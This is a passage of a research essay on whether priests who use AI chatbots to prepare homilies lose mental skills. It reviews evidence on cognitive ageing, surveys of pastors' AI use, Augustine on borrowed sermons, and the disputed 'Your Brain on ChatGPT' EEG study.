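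Even if the boosters do work, the result does little to support Leo's argument. Preparing a homily is more like the memory and reasoning exercises than like picking out objects on a screen, and those exercises had no clear effect on dementia, with or without boosters. The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, since all three training groups did slightly better than the control group. It is also a weak test of what a lifetime of mental work might do, because about ten hours of exercises is very little compared with decades of weekly preaching.

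### "Use it or lose it" in old age

Research on lifelong mental activity offers Leo more support, though its meaning is disputed. Older people who do a lot of mental work tend to score higher on cognitive tests than those who do little. One explanation is cognitive reserve, the idea that education and mental activity give people extra capacity to cope with an ageing or diseased brain, so that symptoms appear later.

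The psychologist Timothy Salthouse proposed a stricter test in *Mental Exercise and Mental Aging* (2006). If mental exercise protects the mind, he argued, active people should decline more slowly than inactive people, and the gap between the two should grow with age. A gap that stays the same size would suggest only that active people started with higher ability. That ability might even be why they are active, just as people who find reading easy tend to read more.

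The difference matters because people who start with higher ability can stay well for longer even if they decline just as fast. Suppose two people each lose one point a year on a test from the age of 65, and that people have trouble living alone below 80 points. Someone who starts with 100 points reaches that level at 85, and someone who starts with 110 reaches it at 95. Education could therefore delay the symptoms of decline, as the theory of cognitive reserve predicts, even if a retired teacher gained nothing by continuing to read.

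Leo's claim implies that people who stop exercising their minds decline faster than those who carry on. If mental activity only raises the level from which people decline, that would not be enough to support his claim. The benefit would also matter most for young people who are still developing their abilities, which is closer to the worry that students will never acquire skills ("never-skilling") than to the worry that an experienced priest will lose his.

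The sociologist Carmi Schooler replied to Salthouse the following year in *Use It—and Keep It, Longer, Probably*. He argued that Salthouse had reasoned badly from the literature and overlooked relevant data. Schooler accepted that nobody yet knew the whole story, but thought that "using" the mind often delays "losing" it to some degree.

Later studies have not settled the argument. In *Intellectual engagement and cognitive ability in later life* (2018), Staff, Hogan and colleagues examined whether people who stay intellectually engaged can offset the decline that comes with age. They studied 498 people from northeast Scotland who were born in 1936 and had taken part in a national survey of schoolchildren in 1947. In The Conversation's *Does problem solving really protect against cognitive decline in old age?*, they wrote that whether "use it or lose it" is true depends on "how much 'it' you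 have to start with", which is close to Salthouse's objection.

*Does type or diversity of activities delay aging-related cognitive decline?* (2026) did find a gap that widened with age, using data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. People who more often did mentally demanding activities at the start of the study declined more slowly afterwards, particularly above the age of 65. Their lead over people with average levels of activity was 0.08 standard deviations at age 55 and 0.15 at age 85, which would be about one point and two points on an ordinary IQ scale.

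This is the pattern Salthouse asked for, but the effect is small, and the researchers did not assign people to be active or inactive. Someone in the earliest stages of dementia may give up crosswords or difficult books years before a doctor notices anything wrong, in which case the decline would have caused the inactivity. Measuring people's activities first and their decline afterwards reduces this problem but does not remove it.

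The finding also concerns people's total mental activity, and is not evidence that any one activity is essential. The Chicago priests with their monthly discussions would presumably count as mentally active even if they didn't write their own homilies.

### Which abilities would a priest lose?

This evidence does not support the strong reading of Leo's first step, that intelligence itself dies when people do not use it. The closest finding to a general loss is that mentally inactive people decline slightly faster in old age, and researchers still disagree about whether inactivity causes this. If it does, the priest who told Leo he had not opened a book since the seminary is at much greater risk than a priest who lets a chatbot write his homilies and spends the extra hours reading theology.

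The modest reading, that a particular ability weakens when unused, fits the evidence much better, but the support is indirect. The disuse studies were about arms and legs. The training studies were about mental abilities, but they measured what people gained from added practice, and none had people stop doing something they already did well. If people gain only the skills they practise, it is reasonable to expect them to lose only the skills they neglect, but that inference would need to be tested. Better evidence would come from people who learned a demanding mental skill and then stopped using it, as some professionals do when a machine takes over part of their work.

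Even on the modest reading, priests cannot use the muscle comparison to estimate how much worse they would get at preparing homilies, or how soon. An unused thigh can shrink by 3% in a week, but a preacher may lose his skill at a very different rate.

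## What does preparing a homily exercise, and how much of it do preachers hand to AI?

Preparing a homily takes several kinds of mental work, and a priest can hand some to a chatbot and do the rest himself. If people mainly lose the abilities they stop using, which abilities he loses depends largely on which parts he hands over. American Protestant pastors mostly say they use AI for ideas and research, though about a quarter say they write or edit sermons with it. No comparable survey of Catholic priests seems to exist.

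### The parts of the work

Pope Francis set out a method for preparing homilies in *Evangelii Gaudium*, his 2013 exhortation on preaching the Gospel. He asked priests to devote "a prolonged time of study, prayer, reflection and pastoral creativity" to it every week, even if that left less time for other important tasks. The Congregation for Divine Worship's *Homiletic Directory*, the Vatican's 2014 handbook for preachers, repeats much of his advice and adds to it.

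A Catholic priest doesn't usually choose which passages to preach on, because the lectionary, the Church's cycle of readings, sets them for each day. He starts by reading them closely. Pope Francis wants him to notice which words recur, how the passage develops and what each character does, and to work out what effect the author intended. If the author wrote a passage to console people, the priest shouldn't use it to correct their errors. The Congregation for Divine Worship tells him to consult commentaries and dictionaries, and to ask why the lectionary begins and ends the passage where it does.

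Then the preacher prays with the text and asks what it means for him. Francis suggests questions such as what troubles the preacher about the passage and what it might change in his life. Francis warns that preachers are tempted to skip this and think about what the text means for other people. Prayer takes sustained attention and some honesty about oneself, though a believer would say it is much more than mental exercise.

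The priest also has to think about who will be listening. Francis says preachers should "never respond to questions that nobody asks", and a priest can only follow that advice if he knows what his parishioners ask. The Congregation for Divine Worship recommends starting several days early, so that events in the parish can shape what he says.

The preacher has to choose one main point from all this. Francis thinks a preacher who doesn't look for the central message of a text will end up with disconnected ideas. Choosing one point means leaving out true and interesting material, which is often harder than finding it.

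Francis wants the preacher to write in plain words and use a good image. He adds that simple language can still be unclear if the ideas come in a confusing order. Neither document makes revising a separate step, but a preacher who rereads his draft would be checking for that kind of confusion. The last step is delivery. The Congregation says that voice and gesture matter, but leaves them outside the scope of its handbook.

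Neither document discusses psychology, so the abilities in this table are inferences from the tasks.

| Part | What it exercises | What a chatbot could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the texts | Close reading, drawing inferences | Summarise the passage |
| Study | Memory, judging between interpretations | Find and condense commentaries |
| Prayer | Sustained attention, self-examination | Nothing, though a finished draft makes prayer easier to skip |
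| Knowing the congregation | Remembering people, imagining how they will hear something | Guess from a general description |
| Choosing one point | Judgment about what matters most | Suggest a theme |
| Drafting | Ordering ideas, finding words and images | Write the text |
| Revising | Noticing faults in one's own work | Criticise or rewrite the text |
| Delivering | Memory, timing, watching listeners' reactions | Nothing, while a priest still gives the homily |

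*Time for Homily Prep*, a Catholic parish resource from Families of Parishes, recommends spending 10 to 15 hours a week preparing homilies, adjusted for factors such as the preacher's experience, memory and creativity. Many priests may fall well short of that target. Among pastors aged 44 and under in the Southern Baptist Convention, a large American Protestant denomination, Lifeway Research found that 27% spent more than 15 hours a week preparing sermons and 5% spent less than five.

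### How many preachers use AI?

The figure journalists quote most often comes from Barna's *New Research*, which reports a December 2025 online survey of 442 US Protestant pastors. Barna, an American firm that studies religion, published the results with Gloo, a technology company. Only 13% of the pastors said they didn't use AI. Half used it for brainstorming, 36% for researching biblical or theological topics, and 24% for writing or editing sermons, as Protestants usually call homilies.

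Barna's claim that writing sermons with AI has "nearly doubled" since 2024 compares answers to two different questions. In 2024, 12% of pastors said they were *comfortable* using AI to write sermons. The later figure is the share who said they *did* write or edit sermons with it, which includes pastors who only ask a chatbot to shorten a paragraph. Pastors can also use AI while being uncomfortable with it, and 40% of those in the later survey said they felt conflicted about AI.

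The same method would also suggest that research with AI had declined, which is hard to believe. Michigan Public's *We asked clergy if they use AI to help write sermons* reports that 43% of pastors in the 2024 survey saw merit in using AI for sermon preparation and research. The later figure, for those who used it for biblical or theological research, was 36%.

Barna admits that the two questions measure different things, but says the direction is clear. Others tend to drop this caveat when they repeat the figure. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 24% of pastors used AI in writing or editing sermons, "up from 12% in 2024". *A Quarter of Pastors Let AI Write Their Sermons* (Fuller, 2026) also omits any mention of editing.

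Preachers' use of AI for sermons has probably grown. ChurchTechToday, a trade publication, describes a survey in which 43% of preachers had used AI for sermon preparation in 2024 and 64% in 2025, with no further rise in 2026. Preparation covers much more than writing, so these figures don't contradict Barna's 24%.

Other surveys found much less use of AI overall. For *Pastors' Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lifeway Research surveyed 1,003 Protestant pastors by telephone between 2 and 24 September 2025 and asked which description best fit their own use of AI for ministry. Ten per cent said they were regular users and 32% were experimenting. Another 18% were waiting for better examples, 18% were deliberately avoiding AI and 20% were ignoring it.

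Lifeway counted 42% of pastors as users, and Barna counted 87% three months later. Pastors can't have changed their habits that fast. Lifeway drew a random sample from a list of Protestant churches, while Barna surveyed pastors online, and people who answer online surveys may be more at ease with technology. A pastor who once made a poster with AI might also tick "graphic design" on one survey but tell an interviewer on another that he was ignoring AI. Scott McConnell, who runs Lifeway Research, says in Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) that some pastors may be using AI without knowing it, because so many everyday tools include it.

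Results also depend on whether researchers ask about the preacher or the church. Studying Congregations' *Where AI Meets the Holy Spirit* (2026) reports that about two thirds of some 6,000 American congregations did not use generative AI in autumn 2025. Use varied most with congregation size. Among congregations with 50 or fewer people at weekend worship, 79% did not use it, compared with 24% of those with more than 250. The heaviest users were also the most likely to limit its use, and several leaders ruled out using it for sermons. One wrote that staff and elders used AI a lot but not for sermon work.

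Catholic priests appear in one survey, Barna's *Technology for Missional Impact* (2026), conducted with Pushpay, which sells technology to churches. Of 1,306 church leaders, 17% said their church used AI to develop sermons. That figure combines Catholics with Protestants and priests with other staff. According to Barna's *How Church Leaders Are Using AI (And What Concerns Them Most)*, the two companies also recruited people through their own networks, so the sample may lean towards churches that already buy software.

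The Protestant figures are a poor guide to Catholic parishes. Many Protestant pastors preach longer than a priest does, so a chatbot could save them more time. But a priest has to preach on set readings every week, and a chatbot can produce something passable about any of them in seconds.

The surveys also leave out Leo's concern that pastors might become worse at preparing sermons. Lifeway offered pastors six possible worries about AI, including errors, bias and plagiarism, and most pastors shared every one of them. Leo's concern wasn't among the six. It isn't among the worries that Barna and Pushpay list either, so we can't tell from these surveys how many preachers share it.

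### Consulting and composing

Catholic priests who have discussed the subject publicly often accept consulting AI but not having it write the homily. *Preach from the heart, not with AI-generated homilies, priest says* (Martínez-Bordiú, 2026) includes several such views, the most vivid from Alberto Figueroa, the bishop of Arecibo in Puerto Rico.

Figueroa was at a meeting of Latin American and Caribbean bishops in Santo Domingo on the feast of St Joseph. Minutes before Mass, someone asked him to preach. A priest saw his dismay and offered to have AI prepare a homily on St Joseph. Figueroa hadn't known this was possible and thought it was a joke. He then refused, saying "I will never accept a machine writing my homilies!" But he did use AI to review *Patris Corde*, Pope Francis's letter on St Joseph, and then preached "quite acceptably", by his own account.

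The bishop still had to quickly decide what to say, put it in order and find the words. He could do this because he had been preaching for years. A newly ordained priest in the same position might have needed the draft, and accepting it would have taught him little about how to cope the next time.

Consulting is harder to distinguish from composing in an ordinary week. Alfonso Peña, a priest at Seville cathedral, told Martínez-Bordiú that AI could help a preacher come up with ideas. But choosing what to say is part of composing, and a priest who asks for ideas before having any of his own skips some of the hardest thinking. Another Spanish priest, Ignacio Amorós, welcomed the time AI saves in finding biblical texts, but also saw spiritual value in searching for them oneself.

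Pauline's *AI and Preaching*, a Catholic guide, tries to solve this by telling preachers to pray with the readings before they use AI. The guide also tells them to treat everything the software produces as a draft, rewrite any useful phrase in their own voice, and remain the "primary author".

Some of the guide's suggested uses go further than that principle implies. One is to have a chatbot pick out three issues affecting local families from material the preacher supplies, and propose ways of addressing them in the homily. That work is part of knowing the congregation. Another is to have AI identify the homily's central theme. This is a sensible way to check whether the theme comes across, but a preacher who relies on AI to find the theme probably hasn't chosen one.

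Jim Morin, a priest who teaches at a seminary in Nebraska, refuses to use chatbots at all. In *A Disembodied Gospel*, he accepts that good priests use commentaries, podcasts and other people's homilies. He argues that the priest must still work through the material these provide, while AI takes over that work. He allows that a priest might use AI as he would a commentary, but doubts that many would stop there.

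Naomi Sease Carriker, a Lutheran pastor in North Carolina, told Michigan Public that ChatGPT wrote her a 900-word sermon in under 30 seconds after she gave it the Bible reading and some blog posts she admired. She thought the sermon was really good but felt that using it would be wrong, and she didn't preach it. She does use AI to start a draft or write a conclusion. Beginnings and endings are often the hardest parts of a talk to write, so she may be giving up a lot of practice even if AI writes only a few sentences.

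According to Fuller, the philosopher Christian Miller sets a different limit. He thinks that preaching an AI sermon without telling the congregation is plagiarism, but that preachers may get help with the form as long as the substance is their own. This works as a rule about honesty, but it doesn't protect a preacher's skill. A priest could tell the congregation every Sunday that a chatbot wrote his homily and still get no practice in drafting. Getting help only with form would also reduce his practice, because finding an image and putting ideas in order are matters of form and a large part of what drafting exercises.

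### An example with invented hours

Suppose a priest prepares 50 Sunday homilies a year and spends eight hours on each. These numbers are invented, as is everything in the table below. In the "lookup" column, he asks AI to find and summarise background material, which saves an hour a week. In the "editing" column, he writes his own draft and AI helps him revise it, which saves half an hour. In the "whole draft" column, he skims the readings, prays briefly, corrects the chatbot's draft and rehearses it.

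| Hours of practice a year | No AI | Lookup | Editing | Whole draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and study | 125 | 75 | 125 | 25 |
| Prayer and thinking about the parish | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Choosing the main point | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Drafting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Revising | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rehearsing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| **Total** | **400** | **350** | **375** | **100** |

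The priest who uses AI for lookup loses an eighth of his practice, but he still does all the work of choosing a point and drafting. The priest who takes whole drafts from AI loses three quarters of his practice, including all of it in choosing a point and drafting. If skills decline when people stop using them, losing all practice in those two tasks is more worrying than getting less practice in the others.

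How often he accepts whole drafts also matters. If he did so only in his five busiest weeks, he would still spend 90 hours a year drafting, so he would probably not lose the skill.

The example also shows that Barna's 24% is a poor measure of lost practice. It would include both a pastor who has AI tidy his sentences and one who has it write everything, although in this example the first keeps 375 hours of practice and the second keeps 100.

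Hours are a crude measure, since a priest can spend an hour revising with AI and think hard or very little. The table also assumes that he prepared conscientiously before using AI. In America Magazine's *Should priests use A.I. for homily help?* (2026), Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley, says ChatGPT or Claude will do a better job than a preacher who stands up to give a homily without having spent time writing it. Such a priest has little preparation time to lose, though he would lose practice at improvising. If he read the chatbot's draft carefully, he might study more than before.

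### What else in a priest's week exercises these abilities?

The priest who takes whole drafts from AI has 300 hours a year to spend on something else. The fourth step of the exercise argument, that nothing else he does replaces the exercise he has given up, is not very plausible for most parts of homily preparation. He can read theology to keep up his close reading and study. He learns what worries his parishioners by visiting them, and he speaks in public at every Mass.

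Choosing a point and finding words for it are harder to replace, but many priests also do this on weekdays. Patheos' *Homiletics* (2016) describes Joseph Levine, a parish priest in The Dalles, Oregon, who gave a different homily at each daily Mass, shorter and more off the cuff than his Sunday homilies. If Levine had used a chatbot only for Sundays, he would still have had to think of something to say and put it into words several times a week. Funerals, weddings, talks to parents or a letter to the parish would have given him more practice.

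An improvised three-minute homily doesn't exercise every skill that a Sunday homily does. The priest has less need to keep a long line of thought in order, and he can't go back and repair a weak passage. Unless he also writes articles or lectures, his normal week offers fewer substitutes for sustained drafting and revising than for any other part of preparation.

A priest may also give AI the other writing that could take the place of homily preparation as exercise. A chatbot that can write a Sunday homily can also write a funeral homily or the parish newsletter. In Barna's survey with Pushpay, 31% of church leaders said their church used AI to create written material such as newsletters, emails and sermon outlines, and 25% said it used AI for social media posts. The more of this writing a priest gives to AI, the stronger the fourth step of the argument becomes.

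The fourth step is therefore most convincing for composing and revising a long talk, especially if the priest has stopped doing his other writing.

### Borrowed sermons before AI

Preachers could avoid writing their own sermons long before chatbots. When Miller called undisclosed AI sermons plagiarism, Fuller brought up examples including the reprinted sermons of John Wesley, the founder of Methodism. The Congregation for Divine Worship recommends books in which biblical scholars reflect on the lectionary readings, but it expects the priest to pray and think about what he reads in them.

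A preacher who borrowed from a printed collection had to find a suitable sermon and, if he wanted it to fit his parish, adapt it himself. A chatbot can do both, and can mention local events such as last week's flood. But a preacher could always read out a printed sermon word for word, which gave him no more practice at composing than reading out a chatbot's draft would.

Leo belongs to the Order of Saint Augustine, and Augustine, a fifth-century bishop, explicitly allowed preachers to deliver sermons written by others. In the fourth book of *De doctrina christiana*, his guide to interpreting and teaching scripture, he wrote that some men speak well but cannot compose anything to say (in English, CCEL's *It is Permissible for a Preacher to Deliver to the People*). He held that nobody should blame them for memorising and delivering what a wise and eloquent person has written, provided they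 do it "without deception".

Augustine saw an advantage in preachers delivering sermons written by someone else, because many could spread the truth while relying on one real teacher, without divisions among them. He did not consider this theft, since the word of God belongs to everyone who obeys it. He thought the real thief was a preacher who spoke well but lived badly. He also allowed that a wicked but eloquent man might write a sermon for a good man who lacked eloquence, and held that the good man would make the words his own by living according to them.

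A defender of AI homilies could argue from Augustine that if a sermon's author may be wicked, the author's faith can't be what makes the sermon worth hearing, so a machine might do as well. That challenges Leo's faith argument, but Augustine was thinking of human authors, and he required the preacher to be honest and live well. Many priests who preach a chatbot's homily would fail the honesty requirement because they don't tell anyone.

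Augustine's permission weakens the exercise argument much less. He gave it to men who could not compose, so they had no such skill to lose, unlike a priest who has written good homilies for thirty years. Augustine's borrowers also had to memorize the text, which takes considerable mental work, whereas a priest can read a chatbot's draft from his phone.

Augustine is closer to Leo on how preachers acquire the skill. In the same work, titled *On Christian Doctrine* in English, he says that able people become eloquent more easily by reading and hearing eloquent speakers than by studying rules, especially if they also practise writing, dictating and finally speaking. By that standard, a seminarian might learn something from reading a chatbot's better homilies, as he might from any good example, but he would still need to write his own.

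Augustine also thought that difficulty could be good for the reader. He wrote that the Bible's obscure passages benefit our minds both through the discovery of truth and through "the exercise of their powers". This is very close to Leo's argument, but it applies to reading rather than writing. It suggests that a priest who asks a chatbot to explain every hard verse gives up some of the exercise Augustine believed those verses provide, even if he writes the whole homily himself.

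## Do people think less while AI writes for them?

People probably think less when they write with a chatbot, though the best-known evidence comes from a small experiment with serious statistical problems. This supports the third step of the exercise argument, that a priest who prepares homilies with AI no longer gets the exercise, at least if he takes whole drafts. Using a chatbot also takes some effort, such as deciding what to ask for and checking its output, but users often seem to skip the checking.

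### Less effort or less ability?

People can think less during a task without becoming less able to do it. Someone who takes the lift instead of the stairs uses his legs less that morning, but they are as strong as ever when he gets out. If he took the lift every day for ten years, his legs might well get weaker, but measuring how little he used them during a ride wouldn't show that. Likewise, researchers can't tell whether people have lost any skill by recording their effort while they use AI. They would have to measure how well those people perform without it.

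The popular phrase "cognitive debt" blurs this distinction. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces the debt metaphor to 1992, when Cunningham used it for software that developers release too early, which saves time at first but causes problems later. Applied to the mind, the metaphor suggests that people who save effort today will be worse off in the future. A study can confirm that they saved effort without showing that it will harm them later.

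*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), which draws on a survey of 299 science and technology students, describes a possible cycle of growing dependence on AI. Students who repeatedly hand over mental work may become less able to do it alone, and then need AI more. They may also come to feel that hard thinking isn't worth the trouble. The researchers say their findings raise this possibility, but they don't claim to have observed it.

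### Writing essays in an EEG cap

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to preparing a homily. Nataliya Kosmyna, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, and her team had students write short essays while wearing caps that recorded their brain activity. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, they recruited 60 students aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston and gave them 20 minutes for each essay. The questions, such as whether we should always think before we speak, came from the SAT, an American university entrance test.

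The researchers analysed 54 of the students, in three groups of 18. One group used ChatGPT as its only source of information, another could search Google but got no AI-written answers, and the third had no internet access. Each student wrote three essays in separate sessions under the same conditions. The study lasted four months, including a fourth session.

The caps used electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up tiny changes in voltage. Like the arm-cast researchers, the team looked mainly at connectivity, but they calculated it from the signals at pairs of electrodes. Strong links suggest that regions of the brain are exchanging information, but researchers can't tell from them what anyone is thinking. EEG also can't precisely locate activity deep in the brain, such as in the hippocampus, where London's taxi drivers differed from other people.

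After each session, the researchers asked the students to quote from the essay they had just written and to say whether they felt it was their own.

| | ChatGPT | Google | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall connectivity | Weakest | Intermediate | Strongest |
| Feeling that the essay was their own | Lowest | Strong | Highest |
| Quoting from the essay | Worse than both other groups | No significant difference from "no tools" | No significant difference from Google |

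The difference in quoting was large. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people working with AI, reports that in the first session, 83% of the ChatGPT group couldn't accurately quote from an essay they had finished minutes earlier.

For the fourth session, 18 of the students swapped conditions and rewrote an essay on a topic they had already covered. Connectivity rose in those who had always used ChatGPT and now wrote without it, but not to the level of the students who had worked unaided from the start. It also rose in those who had always worked unaided and now used ChatGPT. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that this was the opposite of what one might expect.

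Journalists have emphasized the first of these results because it seems to show that ChatGPT's effects linger after people stop using it. But the result comes from only 18 people, and Green pointed out that writing about a familiar topic may use the brain differently from writing about a new one. To rule that out, the researchers would have needed other students who also returned to a familiar topic but kept the same tool.

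Kosmyna thinks the second result may mean that timing matters. If so, a priest who works out what he wants to say before he opens a chatbot would stay more mentally engaged than one who starts from the chatbot's draft. Pauline's guide for Catholic preachers also recommends thinking first. But the familiar topic could also explain the result, so the result is weak evidence for that advice.

### Are the brain results reliable?

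The most detailed criticism comes from Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They praise the researchers for collecting valuable data but think the study was much too small. By their calculation, it would have needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Some comparisons between essay topics relied on only two to four essays per group.

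They also question how the team accounted for chance results. An EEG cap has many pairs of electrodes, and the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on them. With the usual threshold for significance, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results even if ChatGPT had no effect. The researchers say they used a standard correction for this, but Stanković and colleagues couldn't tell from the paper whether the team had applied it consistently.

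Another problem is that the researchers compared groups by counting significant connections, meaning those that were stronger in one group than in another, which ignores how much stronger each connection was. If one group is slightly ahead on 50 connections and the other is far ahead on ten, the first has the higher count, although its brain activity may not be stronger overall. The pattern was also less uniform than the summary suggests. In the beta band, one of the frequency ranges of EEG signals, Stanković and colleagues found more significant connections for the ChatGPT group than for the unaided writers.

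The paper also reports the fourth session inconsistently. In the results, it states that students who gave up ChatGPT quoted their essays more accurately than those who took it up, but in the discussion it states the reverse. The headline finding that students who took up ChatGPT had better recall is therefore hard to rely on.

In *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?*, a critique in a Brazilian communication journal, Evangelista (2026) argues that the study is weak both technically and in its underlying idea of knowledge.

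A larger experiment with better controls could answer many of these objections. But papers published more than a year later still cited the original study of 54 students. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, still listed the study as a preprint in September 2026. Margondai and colleagues treat the study as "suggestive at most", which seems right for the EEG results.

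### What would lower connectivity mean?

Even if the ChatGPT group's connectivity really was lower, they weren't necessarily thinking less. Kosmyna herself told Scientific American that more connectivity is neither good nor bad in itself. It can mean that someone is deeply engaged, but also that they are working inefficiently or are overloaded. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity may reflect shifts in attention, a different strategy or less motivation.

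The simplest explanation for the ChatGPT group's lower connectivity would be that ChatGPT did part of the work. Skill can also reduce effort, and an experienced preacher might plan a homily with less strain than a nervous beginner without neglecting his mind. But the researchers assigned the tools, so there is no reason to think the ChatGPT group were the better writers.

In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, the researchers reject the suggestion that chatbots make people "dumber" and ask journalists not to write about "brain rot", "harm" or "damage". They describe the findings as preliminary on the project's website, also called *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. They acknowledge that they tested one chatbot on students from a small area, and that they didn't separate coming up with ideas from writing them down.

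But the researchers caused some of the alarm themselves. They put "accumulation of cognitive debt" in the title, though they measured hardly anything that could show whether a debt had built up. In the abstract, they wrote that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". Describing lower connectivity as underperformance assumes that more connectivity is better, which Kosmyna denies. The BS Detector's *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* complains that people were already reading the paper "in an apocalyptic manner".

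The quoting result is better evidence of reduced thinking than the EEG, because it doesn't depend on interpreting brain signals. People tend to remember sentences they have struggled over, so if most of the ChatGPT group couldn't repeat one sentence a few minutes later, they probably hadn't struggled much. Other explanations are possible, for example that ChatGPT's sentences were more complicated and so harder to memorise. Someone can also forget the exact words of an essay and still understand its argument. The researchers asked the students about their arguments but, as Stanković and colleagues note, never reported the answers.

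The students' weak sense of ownership is harder to interpret as a mental effect, because a student who feels he didn't really write his essay may be correctly reporting that ChatGPT wrote it.

The students who used Google could quote their essays about as well as those who had no help, which suggests that not all outside help makes people think less. Google helped them find material, but they still had to choose what to use and put it into words, which fits the earlier distinction between consulting and composing. A priest who looks up a commentary and then writes his own homily is more like them than like the ChatGPT group.

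The effect could also be smaller or larger for a priest than for the students in the experiment. The students wrote for a study, under a time limit that some found tight, and may have relied on ChatGPT for that reason. A priest has several days and has to face his parishioners afterwards. But he may be tired and busy, and he has less reason to rework a draft because today's chatbots write much better than the 2024 model the students used.

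### What people report about their own thinking

Experiments with EEG caps are expensive, so much of the research relies on people's own accounts. In 2025 Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, people who mainly handle information, about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. The more confidence workers had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported doing, according to Margondai and colleagues. AI World adds that more confidence went with less perceived effort in four of the survey's six kinds of mental task, including analysis and evaluation.

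This sounds like Leo's warning in January about naive trust in an all-knowing "oracle". But some of these workers may have been right to think less, since someone who uses AI to turn rough notes into a list can reasonably trust it. The survey can't show how often people relaxed because the task was easy, and how often they should have been careful.

People are also poor judges of their own mental work. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, 16 expert programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. People can likewise misjudge how hard they thought. A fluent draft may make even careful checking feel easy, and a frustrating chatbot may lead people to overestimate how much thinking they did.

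Gerlich's study, also from 2025, used critical-thinking scores rather than only people's impressions of their effort. People who used AI tools more had lower scores, and the link was strongest among the youngest. Based on a statistical analysis, Gerlich attributed the link to cognitive offloading, meaning that heavier users handed over more of their thinking. The journal has since published a correction to the paper.

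Gerlich found a correlation, which could have arisen without AI affecting anyone. Suppose 20-year-olds use AI every day and score 60 on a test, while 50-year-olds use it once a month and score 70 because they have had more education and practice. Heavier AI use would then go with lower scores, even though AI caused none of the difference. Researchers can adjust for age, but not for traits they didn't measure.

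Causation could also run the other way, as it could in the studies of mental activity in old age. A priest who always found preparing homilies tedious might be quicker than others to start using a chatbot. Finding that offloading accounts for the correlation doesn't rule this out, since people who were already weaker at critical thinking might offload more as a result.

To show that AI caused a decline, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use it or not and test them before and after. Neither Lee nor Gerlich did this, so their findings fit the exercise argument but can't establish it.

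### Time and diaries

Time spent is a cruder measure of effort than brain activity, but much easier to interpret. *PAUSE* cites a 2026 analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve. They also did worse on some later supervised questions, though that measures learning rather than effort.

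The size of this dataset makes a chance result unlikely, and the students didn't have to judge their own effort. But nobody assigned them to use ChatGPT or go without it, and schools were changing in other ways in the same years. The software would also have been poor at distinguishing students who copied an answer from those who understood the problem sooner because a chatbot explained it. Still, students who get an answer from a chatbot have an obvious reason to stop working on the problem.

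In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) randomly assigned participants to learn about nutrition and meal planning for eight days using either ChatGPT or Google, with Google's AI summaries turned off. They had to spend at least ten minutes a day looking for information and then write a diary entry about how they had done it.

The ChatGPT group handed over much of the work of selecting information, but they put more effort into tracking and steering their own thinking (metacognitive load) because they felt less in control of the search. The extra effort doesn't seem to have helped them much, since on average they learned less than the Google group, particularly when they had to apply or evaluate ideas rather than remember them.

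One reason may be that ChatGPT tended to provide finished products instead of the principles behind them. Someone trying to learn how to plan meals would get a meal plan. Similarly, a priest who only wanted to understand a difficult parable might get a three-point homily outline. This experiment was about research rather than writing, so it suggests that AI can take over some of a priest's thinking before he asks it to draft anything.

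The diaries record what people thought they were doing, so they have the same weaknesses as other self-reports and don't measure effort directly. A much larger study of 1,923 adults who did work-like tasks with AI, published in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* in April 2026, is even less useful for now. By June the journal was investigating the paper after critics questioned its design, data analysis and ethics approval, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026).

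### From composing to checking

Defenders of AI often reply that people who write with it still think, but about different things, such as what to ask for, whether the result is good enough and when to send it back. The writer Venkatesh Rao makes this case in *prompting is managing*, published in Contraptions, and calls the story told about the EEG experiment "basically false". We don't usually accuse managers of letting their minds decay when they delegate work to their staff.

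A post on MindBlog (2025) applies the comparison to the EEG results. It describes the students as apprentices whom the researchers put in a manager's seat, and suggests that low brain activity between bursts of supervision may be "watchful calm" rather than laziness. It also proposes a useful experiment that would compare people using AI both with people supervising and with people writing alone. If an editor working on a colleague's essay showed the same low connectivity as a student using ChatGPT, the result would reflect editing in general rather than AI.

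There is some evidence that the work shifts in this way. Lee and colleagues found that knowledge workers moved from gathering information and solving problems towards verifying and overseeing what the AI produced. Margondai and colleagues think people should move further in that direction, because they can still add most by checking carefully.

People may not check AI's writing carefully, though. Most of the ChatGPT group in the first EEG session couldn't quote a sentence from their essays, which they probably could have done if they had weighed every sentence. *PAUSE* mentions a 2024 study in which novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney frequently copied parts of its pictures and produced less varied designs than people who used an image search or no aid. In the survey behind *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, more advanced students and those with more experience of AI weren't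 automatically more responsible in using it, so longer use alone may not teach people to check its work carefully.

Experiments on people and AI working together are also discouraging. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that pooled 106 experiments, and conclude that people combined with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. They consider automatically accepting the AI's output the most common failure. However, most of the experiments used older, simpler systems than today's chatbots. They also measured the quality of the results rather than how hard people thought, and someone can check a text carefully and still make it worse.

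A priest may be better at checking than these participants. He knows his parish and his theology, and he has to say the words aloud in front of people who know him. He would notice a joke he would never tell. But a competent, slightly dull homily has nothing obvious to correct, and he could approve it after one reading.

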